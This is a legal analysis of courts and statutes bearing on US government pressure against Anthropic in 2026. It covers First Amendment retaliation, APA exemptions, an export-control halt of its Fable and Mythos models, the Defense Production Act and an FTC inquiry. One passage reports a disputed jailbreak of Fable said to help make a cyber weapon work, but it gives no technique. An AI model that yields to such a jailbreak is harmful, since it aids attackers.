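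In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit granted another rehearing in *In re Trump* (2026), a case about a judge's contempt inquiry into deportation flights to El Salvador. A senior Justice Department official told the full court that the judge should refer the former Homeland Security Secretary for contempt and end his inquiry there, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry*.

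The court's membership helps explain this record. It has almost twice as many judges appointed by Democratic presidents as by Republican ones, as Lawfare notes, so a panel with two Republican appointees is not representative of the full court. Henderson's dissent may help Anthropic more than this partisan balance does, because a Republican president appointed her and she sided with the executive in both the Flynn case and the 2025 vote on the board members. Garcia, who wrote the *Hesai* decision, also sits on the full court and may want to settle how that decision's rule on advance hearings applies to Anthropic.

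Still, Morse's record consists of cases the full court chose to hear, and the court lets most panel decisions stand. None of these examples required the judges to overrule a Secretary on equipment for the armed forces during a conflict. A victory in the full court also might not last. In May 2025, six weeks after the full court restored the two board members, the Supreme Court let Trump remove them again while the litigation continued.

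## Can a company win by showing that it was punished for speaking?

The full D.C. Circuit could also rule for Anthropic under the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people or companies for what they say. Judge Lin ruled for the company on this claim. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected it, and Judge Henderson did not decide it because she had already found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

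Companies have reason to add a retaliation claim to their procedural claims because an agency that loses on procedure can send the missing notice, write the missing analysis and impose the same penalty again. But if Hegseth excluded Anthropic to punish its criticism, a hearing and a longer memorandum would not make the exclusion lawful. He could exclude the company later only for a different reason, and he would have to persuade a judge that the new reason was genuine. A retaliation claim also requires more proof than a claim of pretext under the APA, because the company has to show that the Constitution forbids the real reason, not just that officials hid it.

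The First Amendment also limits decisions that officials could otherwise make freely. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a Texas college declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had publicly criticised its governing board. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even if he had no right to a new contract. Similarly, officials may not withhold a government contract from a company because of the company's opinions, even though it has no right to the contract.

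### How a retaliation claim works

Under the test that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied, the company must first show that it engaged in activity the Constitution protects, that the government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. Speech does not have to be the government's only reason.

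If the company shows all three, the government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. This rule comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a new staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at two girls in the cafeteria. The Supreme Court let the board try to prove that it would have dropped him without the call to the station, because it did not want the call to protect him from the consequences of the gestures.

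The government has to show that it would have acted even without the company's speech, not just that it could have. Suppose the founder of Larkfield Systems, the invented software firm, criticises an agency in a newspaper, and the agency then bars the firm because its program failed two security tests. An internal email reads, "After that article, find me something." The email would probably shift the burden of proof to the agency. The agency could still win if it bars every supplier that fails two tests, but it would probably lose if it usually gives such suppliers a month to fix the problem.

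### The government as a buyer

Judges give the government more freedom when it manages its own staff than when it governs the public. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher for writing a letter to a local newspaper that criticised how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but it accepted that an employer needs some control over what its employees say. Courts therefore ask whether the employee was speaking on a matter of public concern, then weigh that speech against the government's interest in running its services well.

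The Supreme Court extended this test to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protected him, subject to the same balancing. It did not decide whether a bidder with no existing contract has the same protection, which could matter to a lab that has never sold to the government.

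At the July hearing, the government's lawyer declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. Umbehr had accused the commissioners of ending his contract for a similar reason.

Judge Lin thought the lenient test did not apply to the measures against Anthropic. The government had barred the company from all federal work and told private firms to stop dealing with it, which went well beyond ending a contract. The government's lawyer conceded that the test does not cover such actions. Judge Lin also thought the government had tried to make a public example of Anthropic to deter other companies, which is a way of governing the industry rather than buying software.

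She added that the government would also lose under the lenient test. How far the government should go in using powerful AI is clearly a matter of public concern, and the measures went far beyond what fear of a poisoned model could justify. Her first conclusion would be harder to apply to the narrower section 4713 exclusion. A court reviewing that exclusion alone could reasonably treat the Pentagon as a buyer and give more weight to its worries about reliability.

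### Pressure through other people's business

Officials can also punish a speaker by pressuring the companies it depends on. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun rights group sued Maria Vullo, who had regulated insurers and banks in New York. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, she publicly urged those firms to reconsider their ties to gun groups. According to the NRA, she also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring such groups.

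The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could proceed with its claim. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to leave it, but they may not threaten third parties to suppress its speech. To distinguish persuasion from threats, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was not personally liable for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

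Vullo had argued that she was regulating insurance, not speech. The government similarly told Judge Lin in the California case that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" because the dispute was about a contract. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting that argument. Hegseth also acted more openly than Vullo was accused of acting, since his post publicly ordered military contractors to drop Anthropic. But *Vullo* helps a company only if the official was trying to suppress or punish speech. The Pentagon can tell contractors to remove a faulty part from a missile without violating the First Amendment, even if the part's manufacturer has criticized the Secretary.

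### The orders against law firms

The nearest parallel to Anthropic's case is the set of executive orders Trump signed a year earlier, in March and April 2025, against five large law firms. The firms had worked for his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in that election.

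The orders directed agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings, refuse to hire them and cancel the firms' government contracts. The orders also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Many large companies have federal contracts, so this requirement gave the firms' private clients a reason to find other lawyers.

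Four firms sued, and all four won in the federal district court in Washington. Judge Beryl Howell ruled for Perkins Coie on 2 May 2025, John Bates for Jenner & Block on 23 May, Richard Leon for WilmerHale on 27 May and Loren AliKhan for Susman Godfrey on 27 June. A Republican president had appointed Bates and Leon. All four judges found that Trump had retaliated against the firms for activity the First Amendment protects, and permanently blocked the orders.

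The fifth firm, Paul Weiss, made a deal. Trump withdrew his order against the firm after a week, when it promised $40 million of free legal work for causes they both supported and agreed to change its diversity policies. Eight more firms then made deals to avoid similar orders. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* says the nine firms promised nearly $1 billion of free work and agreed to change their diversity programmes and hire lawyers of varied political views. It also says, incorrectly, that all nine had already faced orders.

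Masnick (2026) writes in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* that it is unclear how much of the free work the firms have done. He also cites reporting by the legal journalist David Lat that large firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration's policies. They may have other reasons for staying away, but retaliation law exists to prevent this kind of effect, and four court victories did not stop it.

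The government appealed all four rulings. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop the appeals, then changed its mind within a day (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*). The department says the lower courts intruded on the President's constitutional powers. Judges Sri Srinivasan, Cornelia Pillard and Neomi Rao heard the case on 14 May.

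James Pearce, a lawyer at the Washington Litigation Group, thought the government's best hope was a dissent from Rao or a partial victory on security clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The government's argument is strongest on clearances because, under *Egan*, judges must stay out of most decisions about who can be trusted with secrets. Observers expected a ruling within weeks, but the appeals still appeared to be pending in early December.

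The law firms had an easier case than Anthropic on motive. Trump's orders listed his complaints about their clients and former colleagues, and none of the firms had refused to sell the government anything, so the government had few other explanations for the orders. Anthropic, however, had criticised the Pentagon and turned down a contract term in the same week, often in the same sentence.

### Criticism or refusal

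The two courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the government's measures were serious enough to count as retaliation, but they disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin concluded that it was punishing the company for criticising it in public. Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, said that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" (quoted in Reason) and concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

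The outcome of the claim depends on how this disagreement is resolved, because the First Amendment does not generally protect a supplier's choice of contract terms. If the refusal caused the exclusion, Anthropic is left with its statutory and due process arguments, which the majority had already rejected. If Anthropic's public criticism caused it, the exclusion is unconstitutional, however broadly Congress wrote section 4713, unless the government proves that it would have acted anyway.

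Most of the evidence fits both accounts.

| Evidence | As punishment for speech | As a response to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Years of good relations | The two prohibitions had been in the contract throughout, so they cannot explain the sudden hostility | Anthropic had argued for AI safety throughout, so its advocacy cannot explain it either |
| Amodei's statement of 26 February | He criticised the Pentagon publicly, and the posts followed the next day | He gave Anthropic's final refusal, a day before the deadline |
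| Hegseth's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" | Open hostility to the company's opinions | Insults in a post whose real complaint was about access to Claude |
| The charge that Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the military | It must mean public pressure, because the private talks were polite | It means using contract terms to get a veto over operations |
| Michael's emails until 4 March | Officials wanted a public punishment and a quiet deal | Officials angry about criticism would have stopped negotiating |

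Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February is the best evidence for the majority, because he demanded a contract term and did not tell Amodei to stop giving interviews. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January. If Anthropic had signed before the deadline, Hegseth would presumably have dropped the threat, even though the company had been arguing with him in public for weeks.

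Judge Lin thought the government had conceded that accepting the contract term would not have saved Anthropic. She inferred this from its lawyers' statement in the summer that the company might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. But that inference is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's offer in February. The lawyers' statement weakens the government's claim about sabotage more than it shows that the government resented Anthropic's speech.

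Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Anthropic. He wrote that the company "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and he listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. An official who wanted to punish only the refusal had no need to mention the press. Judge Lin also found no discussion in the record of Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. In the passage that Reason quotes, Katsas explains away Hegseth's post but does not discuss these parts of the memorandum.

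The memorandum should at least have shifted the burden to the government, because it lists speech as one of the reasons for an official decision. The government would then have had to prove that it would have excluded a company that refused quietly. In California it asserted this in its briefs, but Judge Lin found little evidence for it. The D.C. Circuit majority never reached that step, because it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. A more cautious court could have accepted that Hegseth had mixed motives and asked whether the refusal alone was enough to cause the exclusion, as the ultimatum suggests it may have been.

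A comparison with a company that quietly refused the same term would help show whether the punishment was for speaking, but Hegseth told Amodei that his other vendors had never raised the concern.

The refusal also explains some of the government's actions better than others. It gives the Pentagon an understandable reason to stop using Claude, but it doesn't explain well why there was a ban at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had no part in the negotiations, or why a boot manufacturer was forbidden to use Claude in its own office. Those measures look more like an attempt to hurt the company. Only Judge Lin had them before her, and her finding about them is convincing. The majority disagreed with her about Hegseth's post, which it read as a complaint about the contract, but it considered the post only as evidence of why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under section 4713.

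The formal decisions are harder to reconcile. Hegseth acted under sections 3252 and 4713 on the same day and for nearly the same stated reasons, so he can hardly have been punishing speech under one statute and responding to a contract dispute under the other. The statutes define risk differently, but that does not reconcile the decisions, because motive is a question of fact.

Judge Lin also had to distinguish a 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling about an executive order that ended union bargaining at many agencies on national security grounds. Talking points released with the order had attacked the unions, but the court thought the President would have signed it anyway. Judge Lin answered that the hostile words about Anthropic were in the measures themselves and that the government had not shown a security reason for such broad measures. The two cases give officials a reason to keep their opinion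 of the target out of the order itself.

### Is refusing to supply a model a form of speech?

Anthropic would have a much stronger claim if the refusal were speech, because the majority's explanation would then be an admission. In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the constitutional scholar Michael Dorf argues that the refusal is not speech. He imagines a company that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that rangers use them only to relocate wolves. The Service demands the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose, including killing the wolves, and punishes the company when it refuses. Dorf thinks this is retaliation for declining to take part in something the company considers wrong, not for speaking. Opinions usually motivate such a refusal, and people often announce them, but that does not make the refusal speech.

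Courts have mostly treated refusals to deal as conduct rather than speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools had kept military recruiters off campus to protest the ban on openly gay soldiers. The Supreme Court held that this was conduct, partly because nobody would understand the protest unless the schools explained it. In 2022 the Eighth Circuit used similar reasoning to uphold an Arkansas law that requires state contractors either to promise not to boycott Israel or to accept lower payment. Both rulings left people free to explain their views.

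FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation, argued in a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other groups that Claude is "fundamentally expressive". In FIRE's view, Anthropic expresses its values by choosing what Claude will say and what it will refuse, so a demand to remove those limits is a demand to change the company's speech. FIRE relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts.

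Dorf allows that Anthropic might have such a claim. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because she would be producing custom expression. A Pentagon order to retrain Claude so that it argues for a policy would resemble that case. The "all lawful uses" term resembles it less, because the two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and a model that picks targets for a drone or sorts location records is not obviously speaking for Anthropic.

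FIRE's argument would also have effects well beyond this dispute. The government often specifies what it wants to buy, and asking for software without certain refusals is not necessarily censorship. If every choice about a model's behaviour were protected speech, companies could also use the First Amendment to challenge laws that require safeguards, such as a rule against helping users make biological weapons. Judges could still uphold some of those laws, but the government would have to meet a more demanding test. Judge Lin did not need to accept FIRE's argument, because she based her ruling on what Anthropic had said about its limits, in public and to the Pentagon. She left the company's broader theories undecided.

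Even if refusing is not speech, a company can still win by showing that officials punished it for what it said about the refusal. Dorf saw evidence of this in the posts by Trump and Hegseth. The rule gives more protection to a lab that explains its refusal publicly than to one that refuses only in a private email. The quieter lab may be less likely to anger a Secretary, but if he excludes it anyway, it will have to rely mainly on the supply chain statutes and its right to a hearing.

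## Which kinds of pressure escape these procedures?

To bring any of these claims, a company needs a decision that a court has power to review, and officials can often avoid making one. Congress has exempted some powers from much of the APA, and the APA does not apply to the President at all. Officials can also get what they want through a conversation or an investigation that never ends in a decision.

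Pressure that escapes review can still be proper. An official who makes a lab fix a dangerous flaw is exercising lawful oversight, and a government buyer who threatens to buy elsewhere is bargaining hard. Pressure becomes coercive when officials use a power given for one purpose to get something else that no law requires. A letter to a lab can fit any of these descriptions, so evidence of why officials sent it is important.

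### Orders from the President

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not cover the President's actions. In the 1990 census, the Commerce Department had counted federal employees stationed overseas, mostly soldiers, as residents of their home states, and Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives. The Court held that the Commerce Secretary's report was not final, because the President could still change the figures before sending them to Congress. The President took the final step, but the Court could not review it under the APA because he is not an agency.

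*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) ruled out another kind of challenge. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which the President had approved on a commission's advice. They argued that officials had violated the procedures in the base closure statute. The Court held that a claim that the President exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. It also held that courts cannot review how the President makes a choice that a statute leaves to his discretion.

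In the California case, Anthropic argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given President Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this separation-of-powers claim. Anthropic had cited four purchasing statutes only in passing, and under *Dalton* a breach of those statutes would not have been a constitutional violation. Anthropic needed to show that the President had clearly exceeded whatever authority the Constitution itself gives him, and Judge Lin thought it had made little attempt to do so.

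But Anthropic could sue the agencies that carried out the order, because section 558 of the APA forbids them to impose unauthorised sanctions. Eight civilian agencies, among them the Treasury and the State Department, argued that they had imposed no sanction and were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping". Judge Lin disagreed, because agency after agency had said it was implementing the President's directive, and Anthropic could no longer seek their business. She ruled against all eight and the Pentagon. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won because their steps looked provisional.

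She also rejected the argument that she could not declare the President's directive unlawful. He was not a party, and her order would stop only the agencies. Steel companies had used the same approach in *Youngstown* (1952), when they blocked President Truman's seizure of their mills by suing his Commerce Secretary.

Anthropic's section 558 victory depended on its constitutional claims. Judge Lin considered the agencies' orders unauthorised because they carried out a directive that violated the First and Fifth Amendments. If a later President's order to drop a lab were two bland sentences, with no insults and no sign of a motive, the lab would do better to argue that each agency broke a particular purchasing statute, a claim Anthropic did not bring.

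### What the exemptions cover

Three statutes give the executive strong economic powers over companies. Only one comes close to falling outside the APA, though people sometimes describe all three that way.

| Statute | APA rules on agency procedure | APA review in court |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Almost entirely exempt, though civil penalties require a hearing first | Exempt |
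| Defense Production Act (1950) | Regulations are exempt, but the Act has its own 30-day comment period | Not exempt |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | No exemption in the Act, though agencies often rely on the APA's exception for foreign affairs | Not exempt |

The export control exemption in the U.S. Code covers all "functions exercised under" the statute. Those functions are not subject to section 706, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions, or section 558, which Anthropic relied on to beat the civilian agencies. They are also exempt from section 702, which contains the government's consent to be sued. A company would have to rely on an older rule that lets judges stop an individual official who acts unconstitutionally or beyond his powers.

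Constitutional claims probably survive, because the Supreme Court reads a statute as barring them only if Congress has been very clear. In the CIA dismissal case, the Court let the employee pursue his constitutional claims even though it refused him review under the APA. A claim that officials misread the export statute is much harder to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court compared statutory claims brought outside the normal review procedures to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It said the challenger must show that an agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

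### The halt to Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department used the export control statute against Anthropic in June 2026, just after the company released Fable 5, a model for general use, and the more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

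Both sides then gave their reasons publicly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

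In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other companies' models could find without any jailbreak.

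Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security reported that the Commerce Department sends these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

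The letter cited two provisions, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers exports that might help military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. That is an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners, and Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits a frontier model better but does not settle whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

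Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, while its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

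The government would probably point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the same rule.

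Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers, such as instructions needed for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

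These are good arguments, and under the APA a judge would have decided independently what "export" means. Outside the APA, the uncertainty favours the government, because a merely doubtful reading does not violate a specific prohibition. Anthropic could also have argued that it was entitled to a hearing first. The government would have replied that leaving a cyber weapon online over a weekend was dangerous, and if Sacks's account is right, it had already asked the company to fix the problem.

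Anthropic complied at once and negotiated. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again and exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. It had added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests to Fable and pass them to a less capable model.

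Anthropic's other commitments are less clear. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June as recording a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, without elaborating. Lutnick later wrote that the two sides had spent the period ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

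One customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable, did sue in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had exceeded the export control statute. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later, which let the government argue that the case was moot. Officials can repeat this with any short-lived order by lifting it after they get a concession and before a judge rules on the merits.

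The way the halt ended looks more like oversight than punishment, because the new safeguards addressed the danger Sacks had described and the department restored Mythos first to organisations it trusted. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. So no other department had formally checked Lutnick's judgment.

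The best evidence would be a test of the same jailbreak on rival models, along with any letters the department sent to their makers. If the jailbreak worked on those models and their makers received no letters, the safety explanation would look much weaker. The full terms of the commitment on "releases" matter too. Ten days before the halt, Trump had ordered agencies to design a scheme under which labs could *voluntarily* submit new models for review before release, as the Atlantic Council notes. If Anthropic had to give officials a say over its future releases to get its products back, Lutnick used an export rule to obtain an approval power that Congress had not granted.

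Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create an emergency power with written findings, strict time limits, judicial review and the burden of proof on the government. Under those conditions, Lutnick could still have acted that Friday evening, but he would have had to explain his decision.

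### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President respond to a declared emergency originating abroad by freezing property and blocking transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. President Trump also used it to impose tariffs on most of the world, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

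The ruling makes it harder for officials to find new powers in the Act's general wording, but it leaves intact the power to freeze and block. Officials would struggle to use that power against an American lab's domestic sales, because the Act requires a foreign interest. They could more plausibly cut off its foreign customers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Act fits remote access to a model better than the export rules do. But Congress has forbidden use of the Act against "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

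A company can challenge an order that an agency issues under IEEPA like any other agency order, as TikTok did successfully in 2020. The declaration of emergency is harder to challenge, because the President rather than an agency makes it and judges seldom question whether an emergency exists.

### What a Defense Production Act order could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, and by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation, according to Lawfare. The threat still matters because the Act covers companies that don't want to sell.

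Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between the demands that Hegseth might have made. The simplest is priority over other customers, which the government regularly demands, including for software. Anthropic would have had to serve the Pentagon first when computing capacity was short, but the two sides were not arguing about that.

Whether the government can force Anthropic to remove the contract terms is a closer question. The Act lets the President require companies to accept contracts and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government could argue that Claude without the prohibitions is the same model under a different contract. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority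 order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government here, though he agrees with another analyst, Charlie Bullock, that neither side has a "slam dunk".

Forced retraining would be much harder to justify under the Defense Production Act. A version of Claude trained to help with targeting or surveillance that the current one refuses looks like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let officials make a company build something it does not supply. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to compel Apple's help, but the FBI was relying on a general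 statute about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel.

An expert quoted by Courthouse News said that no government had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force a company to provide a product it considered unsafe. A judge would therefore have little precedent for either demand.

Anthropic could have challenged a Defense Production Act order in federal district court, including the one in San Francisco, where it is based. The Act once exempted everything done under it from nearly all of the APA, but Congress narrowed the exemption in 1992. It now covers only regulations, and exempts them only from the APA's sections on agency procedure. A letter requiring one lab to accept one contract is an order, not a regulation, so a judge could review whether the agency had authority and adequate reasons. If the President signed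 the order himself, the company would have to sue the officials who enforced it.

Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. If the government had ordered the company to hand over an unrestricted model, that would be too late, because the Pentagon would already have the model.

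A judge could tell genuine need from coercion by looking for a record of what the military lacked and why nobody else could supply it. Hegseth's remark to Amodei about having many other vendors was reasonable in a negotiation, but it undermines any claim that national defence required taking Claude from an unwilling seller.

The power may not last in its present form. Congress has extended the Act only until 11 December 2026, through a stopgap funding law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division A*). In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Under that bill, Hegseth could not have used the power simply because he disliked a contract term, unless the President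 had first declared an emergency.

### Threats and expiring contracts

If Anthropic had accepted Hegseth's terms before the February deadline, there would have been no designation, no administrative record and no lawsuit. The public would have learned that the company had changed its contract. Hegseth's threat is on record only because the company refused, sued, and had its head of policy describe the meeting under oath.

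Courts can stop a threat before officials carry it out if the officials made it to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the listed titles. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but the Supreme Court held that its notices were unconstitutional. A threat over a contract term is harder to fit into this rule because the term is usually not speech.

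When a company gives in to government pressure, outsiders can seldom challenge that pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals and would cause more. If an AI company quietly weakened its privacy terms after a call from an official, its customers would have the same difficulty proving that the call caused the change.

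A useful test for classifying a threat is whether the threatened loss is part of the deal under negotiation. An agency that threatens to buy from someone else is bargaining hard, but one that threatens to bar other companies from buying the company's products is using power that an ordinary customer lacks. The evidence is likely to be emails, meeting notes and the recollections of people in the room, so a company that expects trouble should write down what officials say on the day they say it.

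A company has even less to challenge when an agency declines to renew its contract. Most federal contracts also let the government end them early for convenience. The company can still claim retaliation, but it has to find evidence of the motive in a file that may contain only a price comparison. A judge would want to know whether the agency renewed similar suppliers on similar terms, whether its technical staff wanted to keep the product, and whether they or a political appointee made the decision. If the replacement costs more and performs worse, the agency will need to explain why it switched.

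### Investigations

An investigation can burden a company for years before any official makes a decision. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

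The FTC has broad authority to demand information from companies. Congress lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a lab that exaggerates its safeguards may be deceiving its customers. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate merely because it "wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Courts will enforce an agency's demand if the subject is within its authority, the request is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant.

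A company normally cannot sue first. In consumer protection cases, the FTC usually sends a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena with no immediate penalty for refusing. The recipient can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow it. If the commission refuses, the company can wait until the commission seeks a court order and raise its objections then. Even a formal accusation is not final agency action. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980) that the expense of defending against one does not justify early review.

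*Media Matters v. FTC* is an exception based on the First Amendment. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, reported in 2023 that advertisements on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025 the FTC demanded a wide range of the group's documents, saying it was investigating whether groups had colluded in advertising boycotts. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August with a preliminary injunction. She thought Media Matters would probably prove retaliation, partly because people the FTC's chairman had brought onto his staff had publicly attacked the group. She let Media Matters challenge the demand before any enforcement case because it was already discouraging the group from reporting on the commission. The FTC appealed.

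An AI lab would need similar evidence. Anthropic can point to a year of hostility from other parts of the government, but the President's insults in February do not explain why FTC lawyers wanted its incident reports in October. The commission also went to OpenAI and other companies, which suggests an inquiry into the industry, and a consumer protection agency ought to ask whether a safeguard worked as advertised. Anthropic would have a stronger case if the commission asked it alone for its communications with journalists or its plans for litigation against the Pentagon, or if an official offered to end the inquiry in return for a contract concession.

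### Voluntary commitments

AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

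A company's promise is hard to challenge in court when the company says it made the promise freely and the agency has issued no order for a judge to review. Yet a public promise can acquire legal force later. If a lab announces that it has an independent auditor but has not hired one, the FTC can treat the announcement as deceptive. Officials can therefore obtain something close to a rule without publishing a draft, taking comments or asking Congress.

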